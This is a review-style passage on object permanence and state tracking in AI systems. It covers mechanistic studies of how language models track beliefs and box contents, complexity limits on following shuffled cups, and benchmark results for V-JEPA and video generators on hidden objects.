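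Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024. In one of their simple stories, Bob might fill an opaque bottle with beer and Carla an opaque cup with coffee. When they ask what Carla believes the cup contains, the model reaches "coffee" in four steps:

1. It gives each person, container and drink an ordering ID, a marker for whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are all first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are all second.
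2. It copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where they serve as an address. The marker "second drink" sits beside them.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their markers to the last token of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and fetches "second drink".
4. The model uses "second drink" as a new pointer, finds the word "coffee" and fetches it.

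The team calls each match between a pointer and an address a lookback. To check the account, they ran the model on two stories and copied its internal activity at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In the original story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink. The other story mentioned Carla and the cup first and used new drinks, so the right answer was tea, the first drink.

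Copying activity after layer 56 changed the model's answer to "tea", so the model had already retrieved the word by then. Copying activity between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. But beer was the first drink in the original story, so it is the expected answer if the copied activity means "first drink". The effect was consistent across 80 cases, and it is hard to explain if the model merely associates Carla with coffee.

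The model uses a similar lookback to track what characters can see. If the story says that Bob can watch Carla, the model retrieves information about her actions when it answers a question about Bob's beliefs. Copying the model's internal activity from such a story into its processing of one where Bob can't see Carla changes its answer from "unknown" to the drink.

The model has slots for a person, a container and a drink, and the same procedure works whatever fills them, which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionist networks lacked. But Prakash and colleagues ran these experiments only on stories the model had answered correctly, and nobody in the stories moves a drink after pouring it.

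### Working out the location only when asked

A model might update its record of where the objects are after each move, as a person following a shell game does, or it might search the text for the relevant information only when it reaches the question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities with the seven-box task, mostly on CodeLlama-13B.

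They trained probes on the model's activity at the last word before its answer. If the model had kept a running record, a probe should have been able to predict which box held each object. For objects mentioned in the passage, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Probes that only predicted whether an object was in the box under question were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The team also found no sign that the model works through the operations in order from layer to layer. It seems to collect the relevant facts all at once when it reaches the question.

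A failed probe cannot prove that information is missing, because the model might store it in a form the probe cannot detect. But it makes sense for a transformer to wait until an object's location is needed before working it out, because it can still access the whole passage, whereas an infant who loses track of a toy under a cloth cannot watch the scene again.

The way the model removes objects is more troubling. An instruction to remove the jar from Box 2 attaches a kind of tag to the word "jar", which makes the model less likely to name a jar in any box, not just Box 2. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the word "jar", the model listed the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The original test could not reveal this flaw because each object appeared in only one box and a removed object never returned. The team wrote 300 new passages for each of three situations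 in which the tag should cause errors, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The passage removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the passage removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The passage removes a peach from one box, then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

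The hat example is weak evidence, because a sensible reader might assume that the writer got the box number wrong. The pill example is stronger evidence, because taking a pill from one box does nothing to a pill in another, and a model that answers otherwise has failed to distinguish two objects with the same name. Erasing the tag corrected 73% of CodeLlama's errors with the pills and 74% of Llama's, so the tag was probably the main cause. The larger model did much better with the peach, so at least one of these faults is not common to all language models.

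### A ball under three cups

The box task lets a model wait and search because most operations name the object they move. In a cup-shuffling game, nobody mentions the ball after the start. Suppose it begins under the left-hand of three cups, and a performer makes four swaps:

| Swap | Cups that change places | Where the ball is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left and middle | middle |
| 2 | middle and right | right |
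| 3 | left and middle | right |
| 4 | middle and right | middle |

Each swap is a permutation, a rule for where the contents of every position go. Composing permutations, which means doing one after another, gives a new permutation. Together, these four swaps send left to middle, middle to right and right to left. The order matters. Swaps 1 and 2 take a ball from left to right, but in reverse order they would take it only to the middle.

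A network can combine swaps instead of making them one at a time. Swaps 1 and 2 combine into a single rule (left to right, middle to left, right to middle), and swaps 3 and 4 make the same rule. Applying this rule twice takes the ball from left to right and then to the middle, which is the correct answer. Pairing rules like this handles four swaps in two rounds, eight in three and 1,024 in ten. Computer scientists call this an associative scan. Drożdż and Heilbron report that Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas (2025) found it in transformers trained specifically to compose permutations. Tang and colleagues did not find such an orderly process in models solving the box task, and suspect that naming the objects makes it unnecessary.

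Three cups also allow a quicker method. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2 from left to right, and let the numbers wrap around, so that −1 counts as 2 and −2 counts as 1. Swapping 0 and 1 sends a ball at position x to 1 − x. Swapping 1 and 2 sends it to 0 − x, and swapping 0 and 2 sends it to 2 − x. The constants for the four swaps above are c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0, c₃ = 1 and c₄ = 0, and the ball starts at x₀ = 0. Putting each step into the next gives:

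x₄ = c₄ − c₃ + c₂ − c₁ + x₀ = 0 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 0 = −2

This wraps around to 1, the middle. The whole game is now one sum, and a network can add all its terms together without following the ball.

### Why five cups are harder

The idea still works for four cups, though it needs a more elaborate series of sums. It fails for five because the permutations of five items do not break down into simple sums. For the same reason, there is no general formula for solving fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots.

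This matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of rounds of computation before producing each word, however long the text is. Theorists have shown that if its numbers have limited precision, everything it can compute in one pass falls into TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that allows the circuit's depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The depth of the pairing method grows in the same way.

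Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow five cups through arbitrarily many swaps in one pass. This limit does not determine whether a particular model can follow 12 swaps, or even several hundred, because a model with enough layers could follow any given number.

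Writing out the steps removes the limit. If a model writes "the ball is now in the middle" after each swap, the next step depends only on that sentence and the next swap, so it takes a small, fixed amount of work. A game with 100 swaps gets 100 passes through the network instead of one. Tang and colleagues cite several theoretical papers that support this, and they suggest that intermediate steps also help because some of a model's internal tags fade over long passages. Mistakes can still build up if the model doesn't correct them. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

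The cup game is a demanding test of state tracking, and researchers have also filmed it to test vision-language models. But a program of a few lines can play it perfectly without any concept of a cup.

### Pulleys that lift nothing

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, used pulley systems to test whether models can work out how objects affect each other from a description of where they are. They gave models the source code for diagrams of ropes, pulleys and weights, but not the pictures. They then asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight.

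Their first study used 810 diagrams with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5, and showed each one five times. The best of four models, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, gave the correct mechanical advantage 26.1% of the time, while always giving the same answer would have scored 20%. The other three, versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, scored between 23.1% and 23.7%. The models mostly ignored irrelevant details, such as the height of the ceiling. The number of pulleys best predicted their estimates, but although it usually rises with mechanical advantage, it does not determine it.

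Robertson and Wolff then paired each working system with a random arrangement of the same parts and asked the same four models which had the greater mechanical advantage. The models chose the working system 80.7% of the time on average, but their explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 once wrote that the working system had more pulleys when both had three.

In the final study, the broken systems looked properly connected but passed no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus chose correctly 50.8% of the time on average, no better than guessing. GPT-4o alone scored 55.3%, but this does not seem to reflect understanding. If it had understood some of the diagrams, it should have got those right whether the working system was on the left or the right, but it showed no such consistency.

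The question was slightly unfair because it gave no indication that one system might not work, but a person who traced the rope would have noticed. These models seem to have identified which parts were present, and roughly whether they were in order, without working out what would happen when someone pulled the rope. Robertson and Wolff ran the last study in May 2025, and both models now have successors.

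### Turning around in an imaginary kitchen

A real object also has a location, so the same fridge can be to the left of one person and behind another. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on such spatial relations, using written descriptions of 100 simulated homes in eight languages. Their benchmark, MentalMap, has six levels. The easiest three cover facts in the description, such as where objects are. Level 3 requires a change of viewpoint, such as working out the direction of an object after the observer turns. Level 4 requires models to identify what has changed after someone moves things, and level 5 requires a structured map of what is inside what.

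The thirteen models' scores did not fall steadily from level to level. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89.2% on the simplest facts, 26.4% on viewpoints, and 56.9% on moved objects. Gemma-3-27B rose from 28.7% on viewpoints to 70.6% on moved objects. Pan and colleagues report that, in every language, any model with a reasonable score on the simplest facts scored less than half as high on viewpoints. Their appendix has no scores on the simplest facts for GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5-Flash, so readers cannot check the claim for those two models.

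Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 10.2% to 42.7% on viewpoints but lowered Qwen2.5-7B by 15.6 points. Matched pairs would also have exposed a problem with one of the viewpoint tasks, a yes-or-no question about rotation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% on it in English and between 0% and 3% in most other languages. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the model probably had a different default answer in different languages. Without this task, the drop remained in 69 of 72 combinations of model and language.

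Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. The speakers scored 0% on questions about viewpoints in all eight languages and 41.1% on questions about moved objects. The team concludes that the drop in scores comes from having to remember a scene described only in words, not from a defect in language models.

That may be part of the explanation, but it is hard to believe that a score of zero in every language reflects people's real ability, since adults can usually say what is on their left after they turn around. The team counted skipped questions as wrong, and all the skipped questions were about viewpoints or several moves, so some people may have given up. The pilot is a good reason not to treat the models' low scores as proof that they lack a human ability, but it is too small and too odd to show that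 people and models fail for the same reason.

### Objects or entries in a ledger

One interpretation of these results is that the models record which word goes with which place, such as "coin" with "basket", and update the record as they read new sentences. The words need not refer to objects. The models that Drożdż and Heilbron tested tracked justice from a basket to a drawer as well as they tracked a key. The models that left the second pill out of its box seem to have deleted the word "pill" when they should have removed only one pill. The pulley systems caused trouble because the answer depended on how the parts would act on each other, which such a record doesn't include.

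The opposite interpretation is that understanding a hidden object in a story amounts to keeping an accurate record of where it is. People can also play along with a story about justice in a drawer. The models kept track of objects' locations through irrelevant sentences, updated them after relevant ones and did so even for words they had never seen, which meets the requirements of invariance and sensitivity within this one format. People also make mistakes, and their score of 65.0% on the fourth level of the tidying stories does not mean that adults lack object permanence.

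The two interpretations predict different answers when a story leaves out a physical consequence. Suppose Anna drops a marble into a cup, turns the cup upside down on the table, then carries the cup to the kitchen. A model that only records which container the marble was put in would place it in the kitchen, while a model that represents the marble as a physical object would leave it on the table. A correct answer to this one example would prove little, because people have published many similar puzzles. A large set of new puzzles would be informative if it included matched controls, such as a version of this story in which a tight lid keeps the marble in the cup.

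For CodeLlama-13B, the errors with the pills are evidence for the ledger. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.1-70B, which made fewer than half as many of those errors and almost none with the peach. Both models had to answer without writing out any steps, so their errors are a poor guide to what newer models can do when they reason through a story first.

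## Object permanence in networks trained to predict video

A network trained on video has to infer that objects persist out of sight, whereas a story can state that a marble is still in a closed box. Researchers test whether a network has learned this with violation of expectation, a method also used with infants. Much of this work concerns V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), a predictive video model from Meta.

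### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA trains on ordinary footage, such as cooking tutorials and people playing basketball, without labels or any instruction in physics. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the procedure:

1. The program takes a clip of up to three seconds, made up of 16 frames, and cuts it into 1,568 small blocks, each 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames long.
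2. It masks large regions of the picture for the whole length of the clip.
3. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into a representation, which is a list of numbers for each block.
4. A predictor uses that representation to predict the representation of the masked blocks.
5. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the complete clip. The program compares its representation of the masked blocks with the prediction, then adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

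A network that predicts pixels has to try to predict how every leaf on a tree will flutter, although nobody can do this exactly. V-JEPA's encoder can leave out such details because V-JEPA learns its representations and how to predict them at the same time.

This freedom creates a risk that both encoders will produce the same numbers for every clip, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Changing the target encoder slowly helps prevent this. After each training step, its weights move only a small fraction of the way towards those of the first encoder, initially 0.2%.

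The masks cover the same regions from the first frame to the last, so V-JEPA is never trained to predict the future. When Garrido and colleagues also masked the last quarter of each clip, which does require this, the network seemed to do slightly worse on their physics tests. Masking randomly scattered blocks lowered its score on one benchmark by only about 5 points.

### Turning prediction error into a surprise score

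To test V-JEPA, researchers stop its training, show it some frames and have it predict the representation of the frames that follow. The surprise score at time t is the distance between the prediction and what actually comes next:

S(t) = ‖ p(f(C frames from time t)) − g(next M frames) ‖₁

Here f is the encoder, p is the predictor and g is the target encoder. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed numbers. The program calculates this sum repeatedly along the video and averages the results. The network gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher average.

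Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then drops. In the possible video the ball is there, and in the impossible one it is gone. The two videos are identical until the screen drops, so the network makes the same prediction for both. Using invented numbers, say it predicts a representation of (0.8, 0.3) for the next moment. If the frames with the ball give (0.7, 0.4), the surprise score is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the frames without it give (0.1, 0.3), the score is 0.7 + 0 = 0.7.

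| Moment (invented scores) | Possible video | Impossible video |
|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ball rolls in | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ball is behind the screen | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Screen drops | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.475 |

The network gets this pair right. Comparing the highest scores would have given a tie, because the ball's arrival is hard to predict in both videos. Garrido and colleagues found that average scores work better for comparing paired videos. The highest score works better for judging a single video, because the average depends heavily on how hard the rest of the scene is to predict.

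Real differences are much smaller than the one in this example. On the permanence pairs in one benchmark, the possible videos had an average surprise score of about 0.56, and the impossible videos scored only 0.0078 higher. This difference of about 1.4% is meaningful only because the two videos in a pair are otherwise the same.

### Near-perfect scores on simple scenes

Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks, each with a chance score of 50%. IntPhys has computer-generated scenes of simple objects that vanish, change shape or jump from place to place, sometimes behind a wall. GRASP, also computer-generated, covers ten physical properties, including solidity and collision. InfLevel-lab uses films of real objects and covers permanence, gravity and solidity. The largest V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab.

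To study each property separately, the team trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks of the same design. Untrained networks have learned nothing about objects, so any success must come from chance or from accidental differences between the videos.

| Object permanence | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
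| InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA's advantage on permanence holds across two kinds of animation and real film, which is some evidence of invariance. But training did not significantly improve its performance on solidity or collision. The swinging-screen experiment required infants to grasp both permanence and solidity, and V-JEPA showed evidence of only permanence.

InfLevel-lab's solidity test is unfair to V-JEPA because the answer depends on an earlier clip of the container, which V-JEPA cannot retain. This limitation does not explain V-JEPA's poor results on GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate is too low to capture collisions well and that objects rarely interact in the training videos.

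V-JEPA needed surprisingly little variety in its training video. A version trained on 128 hours of video still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property, which is relevant to whether core knowledge has to be innate. However, the team kept total training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this version processed the same 128 hours about 2,000 times.

The published scores are also a best case, because for each property the team chose the context length (the number of frames V-JEPA receives before it predicts) that gave the highest score. This matters little for IntPhys, because scores there barely depended on context length, and the untrained networks stayed near 50% even though their context lengths were chosen the same way. On a private IntPhys test set, with 3,600 videos per property, the largest V-JEPA got 0.28% of permanence pairs wrong, compared with 12.5% for people. The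 GRASP scores deserve more caution because they varied most with context length, even for untrained networks.

Judging videos one at a time was much harder. The error rate here is how often a possible video gets a higher surprise score than an impossible one from a different scene, so guessing gives 50%. When the violation of permanence happened out of sight, the largest V-JEPA had an error rate of 28.1%, about the same as people (30.0%). A smaller V-JEPA had an error rate of 47.8%, so its scores were almost useless without a matched video for comparison.

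### Whether the representation is what matters

Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, and two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did little better than untrained networks. The team concluded that predicting in a learned representation is the key to acquiring intuitive physics.

Later results make this less certain. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) ran the original IntPhys test on Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that predicts compressed codes and then turns them into pixels. Cosmos scored no better than chance when they measured its errors in pixels, but about 85% when they measured its errors in the codes. Because the network was the same both times, its low score in pixels did not mean that it lacked the relevant knowledge. VideoMAEv2's low score could have a similar cause.

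Different teams also get different results on the same benchmark. *Back to the Features* (2025) reports 98.4% for Cosmos on IntPhys permanence and 78.3% for a large V-JEPA, while Bordes and colleagues found that V-JEPA scored well above Cosmos on IntPhys as a whole. V-JEPA seems to do much better than untrained networks on IntPhys, but its exact score and its lead over other trained networks seem uncertain.

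### A harder benchmark

Bordes and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the V-JEPA study, released the IntPhys 2 benchmark in June 2025. Its scenes are made in a video-game engine with realistic lighting and shadows, and last about ten seconds. In some scenes the camera stays still while a cup, a sheet or a rising hot-air balloon hides the object. In others the camera moves away or passes behind a barrier. Objects can stay hidden for longer than in the earlier benchmarks.

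Each scene has four videos. In a permanence scene, for example, a box could be empty or contain a ball at the beginning, and be empty or contain a ball at the end. Only two of the four combinations are possible. Every beginning and every ending appears once in a possible video and once in an impossible one, so a network cannot succeed by recognising an odd-looking frame. The original IntPhys has the same design.

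The main set contains 1,012 videos that test permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity and solidity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, including V-JEPA 2, Meta's successor to V-JEPA.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30 | 53.75 | 63.46 | 67.65 |
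| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22 | 57.51 | 59.62 | 57.35 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40 | 53.75 | 63.46 | 50.00 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42 | 49.41 | 51.92 | 41.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39 | 55.63 | 64.42 | 58.82 |
| People | – | 96.44 | 100.0 | 99.26 |

The predictive models had the easier task of comparing two videos, while people and Gemini judged each video separately. Bordes and colleagues also ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result in each column.

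This matters most for the permanence scores, which come from only 52 pairs with a fixed camera and 68 with a moving one. V-JEPA got 33 and 46 right. Random guessing would do at least as well about 4% of the time with the fixed camera and 0.3% with the moving one. Taking the best of 12 independent attempts raises those chances to about 35% and 3%. The real runs were not independent because they used the same videos, but V-JEPA's fixed-camera score is still weak evidence of permanence, and VideoMAEv2 matched it. The moving-camera score is better evidence that some grasp of permanence survived.

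V-JEPA 2 got 291 of 506 pairs right overall, which is also unlikely to be luck. But the ability is slight at best. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.40% in the single run Bordes and colleagues did on a separate held-out set. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues at New York University, 2025) reports a score of only 52% for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2. The V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of video scored 54%, and one trained on footage from children's head cameras scored 50%.

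### Simple scenes or short memory

One explanation for V-JEPA's fall from 98.30% to 53.75% is that its earlier success depended on simple scenes. It might have learned how plain shapes behave near plain walls, but nothing general enough to apply to a suitcase in a car park. Alternatively, V-JEPA may have a more general concept of object permanence, but short context windows and low frame rates prevent it from showing this.

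The IntPhys 2 scores don't suggest that realistic scenery was the main cause of V-JEPA's fall in accuracy. V-JEPA scored 52.00% on the easy part, where brightly coloured spheres and cubes move on a tiled floor, and 57.42% on the hard part, which has realistic objects and cluttered backgrounds. V-JEPA 2 scored 54.00% and 59.38%. These differences may be noise, but if scenery were the main problem, V-JEPA should have done better on the easy part. Camera movement does not explain the fall either, because scores with a fixed camera were also close to chance. Even the easy scenes contain unfamiliar kinds of event, so V-JEPA may have learned something tied to the particular events in IntPhys.

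There is more direct evidence that memory is a problem. V-JEPA did best with a window of 16 frames at six frames per second, which covers less than three seconds. Bordes and colleagues note that most of the IntPhys 2 videos are impossible to judge with a window this short. If the window starts after a ball has gone behind a wall, the model has no way to know there was a ball. A person who saw only those frames would do no better, so these failures are not evidence for or against object permanence.

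A longer window did not solve the problem. V-JEPA 2 did best with 48 frames, or eight seconds of a ten-second video, and still scored only 57.51%. Bordes and colleagues also looked closely at one simple scene in which a ball disappears. They gave V-JEPA 20 frames of context, using every tenth frame of the video, which they thought was enough to include the ball before it disappeared. Yet V-JEPA's surprise score was no higher when the ball failed to reappear than when it came back.

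V-JEPA trained on clips of only 16 frames, so it may never have learned to use information from further back than that. If so, its short memory limited what it learned as well as what it could show in tests. A hidden ball continues to exist no matter how long it stays hidden, so a network that keeps track of it for only two seconds lacks the invariance that a stable concept requires, even if it has learned something real about hidden objects.

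### When the score misses the surprise

The surprise score itself may be part of the problem. On IntPhys, V-JEPA succeeded with surprise scores that differed by about 1.4% between videos that matched pixel by pixel. In IntPhys 2, clouds can drift differently between paired videos, and video compression can add small differences. Su and colleagues found that surprise scores rose and fell in nearly the same way in possible and impossible videos, whether or not the model got the pair right, and concluded that the average surprise score is very sensitive to noise.

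One remedy is to measure surprise only where and when the violation becomes visible. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tried this on a partly trained V-JEPA, using 150 pairs from another set of simple animations. The local and whole-scene scores disagreed on 43 pairs. The local score was right on 24 of these and the whole-scene score on 19, so measuring locally did not improve the results much. But it showed that some correct answers came from unrelated parts of the picture. In one pair, the whole-scene score favoured the correct video by 0.0007, even though the error at the site of the violation was larger for the possible event.

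Something similar happened on an IntPhys pair, for three of the four models that Xu and Cai tested. They suspect that the possible video was harder to predict because it contained a moving object that was missing from the impossible one. If so, a network could get half of the pairs wrong even though it expects hidden objects to persist. Let L be the ordinary prediction error, D the extra error from having a ball to predict, and P the extra error when something impossible happens. The four videos of the box then have these scores:

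- ball at the start, ball at the end (possible): L + D
- ball at the start, empty at the end (impossible): L + P
- empty at the start, empty at the end (possible): L
- empty at the start, ball at the end (impossible): L + D + P

The impossible video's lead is P − D in the first pair and P + D in the second. If D is larger than P, the network gets the first pair wrong and the second right, for a score of 50%. Adding the two leads gives 2P, because D cancels out. Combining the results from all four videos can therefore detect an expectation that scoring each pair separately would miss. The sum is still zero if P is zero, but a score near 50% does not prove that P is zero.

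### What the middle layers contain

Researchers can also look for the missing knowledge inside the network. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. The probes' accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, jumped to roughly 85–95% about a third of the way through the encoder, and declined towards the output. The pattern was similar for permanence, shape constancy and continuity.

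The team also made animations of a single rolling ball. Probes could read the ball's speed from the early layers, but they could read its direction clearly only at about the depth where they could tell possible events from impossible ones. To find out what produced this change, the team blocked connections in those layers between moments close together in time. The probes' accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. V-JEPA 2 seems to rely on comparing nearby moments, which is consistent with its trouble with objects that disappear for a long time.

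In V-JEPA 2, the part of the internal activity that encoded direction overlapped with the part that distinguished possible from impossible events no more than two random parts would. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model has separate representations for separate tasks. A physics engine, the program that moves objects in a video game, would instead store a ball's direction once and use it for every task. The result is some evidence against a single, reusable record of each object in V-JEPA 2, though the two parts were identified using very different videos, which may account for some of the separation.

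It is also unclear how many features carry this information. Joseph and colleagues had to remove about 20 independent features before a probe could no longer distinguish possible from impossible videos. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports that removing two or three was enough. Both used IntPhys, which has only 360 labelled videos, so small differences in method could change the count a lot.

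The decline towards the output matters for the surprise score, which normally compares representations from the end of the encoder. When Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on different layers, those using the middle layers did best on IntPhys, so the usual score may understate what V-JEPA 2 represents. But the probes learned from labelled examples of impossible events, so their results may overstate it. A probe could do well when an object vanishes in plain view just by detecting sudden jumps, without any information about hidden objects.

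### How to tell the explanations apart

IntPhys 2 simultaneously changed the scenery, the events and how long objects stay hidden. A better test would vary the scenery and the hiding time separately, giving four combinations. The two explanations predict the same results for the two combinations closest to the existing benchmarks and different results for the other two.

| | If V-JEPA depends on simple scenes | If V-JEPA is limited by memory |
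|---|---|---|
| Simple scene, hidden for half a second | Passes | Passes |
| Simple scene, hidden for six seconds | Passes | Fails |
| Realistic scene, hidden for half a second | Fails | Passes |
| Realistic scene, hidden for six seconds | Fails | Fails |

The six-second tests would need a window that includes the object before it disappears. Otherwise a failure would again show only that V-JEPA never received the information. Versions in which the object vanishes in plain view would be a useful control, since a network that fails those has a problem other than remembering hidden objects. Researchers could also train V-JEPA on longer clips. If that raised its scores only for long disappearances, the earlier limit probably came from its training.

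Probes could also help if researchers used them to locate the hidden ball itself. A researcher could train a probe to read the ball's position while the ball is visible, then check how long the probe keeps working after the ball goes behind a wall. If the probe stopped working at once in realistic scenes but not in simple ones, that would favour the first explanation. If its accuracy faded after two or three seconds in both, that would favour the second.

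A limited search found no IntPhys 2 score for any model released in 2026, so these results do not show what current models can do. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that, in three simulated environments, a newer predictive model gave consistently higher surprise scores when objects suddenly jumped to random places. This tests whether a network expects objects to move continuously, and a network could pass without tracking hidden objects.

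## Objects out of sight in generated video and for acting agents

Researchers can test V-JEPA on object permanence without requiring it to show where a hidden object is. A video generator has to draw the object when it comes back into view, and an agent has to find it, like the infants in Piaget's search task.

Suppose a generated video begins with a glass under a running tap. The camera turns to the window for five seconds and then turns back. The generator has to meet three demands:

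- Return: there is a glass under the tap again.
- Preservation: it is the same glass, in the same place, in the same kitchen.
- Updating: the glass is fuller, because the tap kept running.

A generator that pastes the old picture back in would return and preserve the glass but fail to update how full it is. One that invents a new kitchen might draw a fuller glass, but it would be a different glass. Researchers also need to check that the camera turned away, because if the generator never moves the camera, the glass is never hidden.

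### Turning the camera away and back

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WRBench, a benchmark that tests whether video generators update objects while they are out of view. In one test, a cat starts on a bedroom floor, and the prompt says that it jumps onto the bed while the camera turns away and comes back, so the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. The project page shows one generator getting this right. Another moves the cat along with the camera, and a third turns the camera back but doesn't clearly show the cat on the bed.

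The team used 25 kinds of scene and independently varied whether the object moved and whether it changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over. The camera stayed still, turned left to right, or turned right to left. In all, 23 generators produced 9,600 videos.

Lu and colleagues score each video in stages. They first check whether the camera moved as requested, whether the picture stayed intact and whether the event looked right while it was visible. A vision-language model then decides whether the object left the view and came back clearly enough to judge. After these checks, a second vision-language model, Qwen-3.5-9B, answers yes-or-no questions about the object's position and state. The score is the average probability this model gives to the correct answers, so a score of 0.62 does not mean 62% of the videos were right.

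Only 2,073 of the videos (21.6%) hid the object and brought it back clearly enough to judge, though the full set includes videos in which the camera was meant to stay still. The generators differed widely, partly because they received different information about the scene and the camera.

| Generator | Scene or camera information | Videos with a judgeable return | State score while visible | State score after return |
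|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | Stored 3D scene | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | Source video | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| HyDRA | Source video | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.2-A14B | Camera controls | 17.6% | 0.625 | 0.649 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | Written request | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |
| Kling v2.6 | Written request | 3.3% | 0.674 | 0.617 |

The generators that received only a written request tended to keep the object on screen, so they appeared to do well but were rarely tested on hidden objects. Larger models did not help much. Going from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters in the Wan-Fun 2.1 family raised the share of judgeable returns from 13.8% to 18.2% but lowered the state score after return from 0.657 to 0.621. Lu and colleagues conclude that current generators bring an object back as it was when the camera moved away, without the changes that happened while it was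 hidden.

The scores support only part of that conclusion. For 14 of the 23 generators, the state score was higher after the object returned than while it was visible. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of videos. Still, it suggests that many generators have trouble generating the event whether or not it happens on camera.

Changes made in place, such as folding or tipping over, are better evidence of a memory problem. They lowered the score for an object's state after it returned to view by 0.068 (p < 0.001), while the drop for visible objects was 0.031 and could be noise. Lu and colleagues suggest that an object that moves gives the generator a new location to track, while one that changes in place does not. But changes in place also lowered the score for an object's visible position by 0.114, so some of the errors start before the object is hidden.

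### Events that never start

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video generators on 200 cases in which people, objects and surroundings should stay the same and 60 in which something should change. It scored separately whether an event started and whether it continued properly, because a generator cannot continue an event off screen if it never started it.

HY-WorldPlay scored best on all seven measures of preservation, yet it started only 31.7% of the events it was supposed to show. A generator that tends to keep everything still will score well on preservation for the wrong reason, like the program that always answers "the same" on a conservation test.

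Zhou and colleagues also moved the camera away and back as many as three times, comparing the view after each return with the opening view. The generators' scores fell over successive returns, even when the camera had returned to the right position. Turning the camera up and down after turning it left and right lowered one measure of the surroundings by a further 0.152. One successful return is therefore limited evidence that a generator will preserve a scene.

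### High scores from a still camera

*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared generated videos with 360 reference clips, 196 made in a game engine and 164 filmed indoors. The filmed clips show 30 physical processes, such as someone pouring powder, that continue while the camera pans away and back. Ten generators, most from 2024 and 2025, received the first frame and a written description, and seven of them also received camera or action controls.

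The Object Reappearance Score covers the frames in which the object should be back in view. It is the share of those frames in which a detection program finds the object, multiplied by the program's average confidence. If the program finds a cup in 80 of 100 frames with an average confidence of 0.7, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

HunyuanWorldPlay scored highest at 0.582, followed by LingBot-World at 0.381, and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored lowest at 0.157. As the example shows, a generator can score just below 0.6 even when the object comes back most of the time. The score measures only whether the object comes back, since the program would detect an empty glass as readily as a full one.

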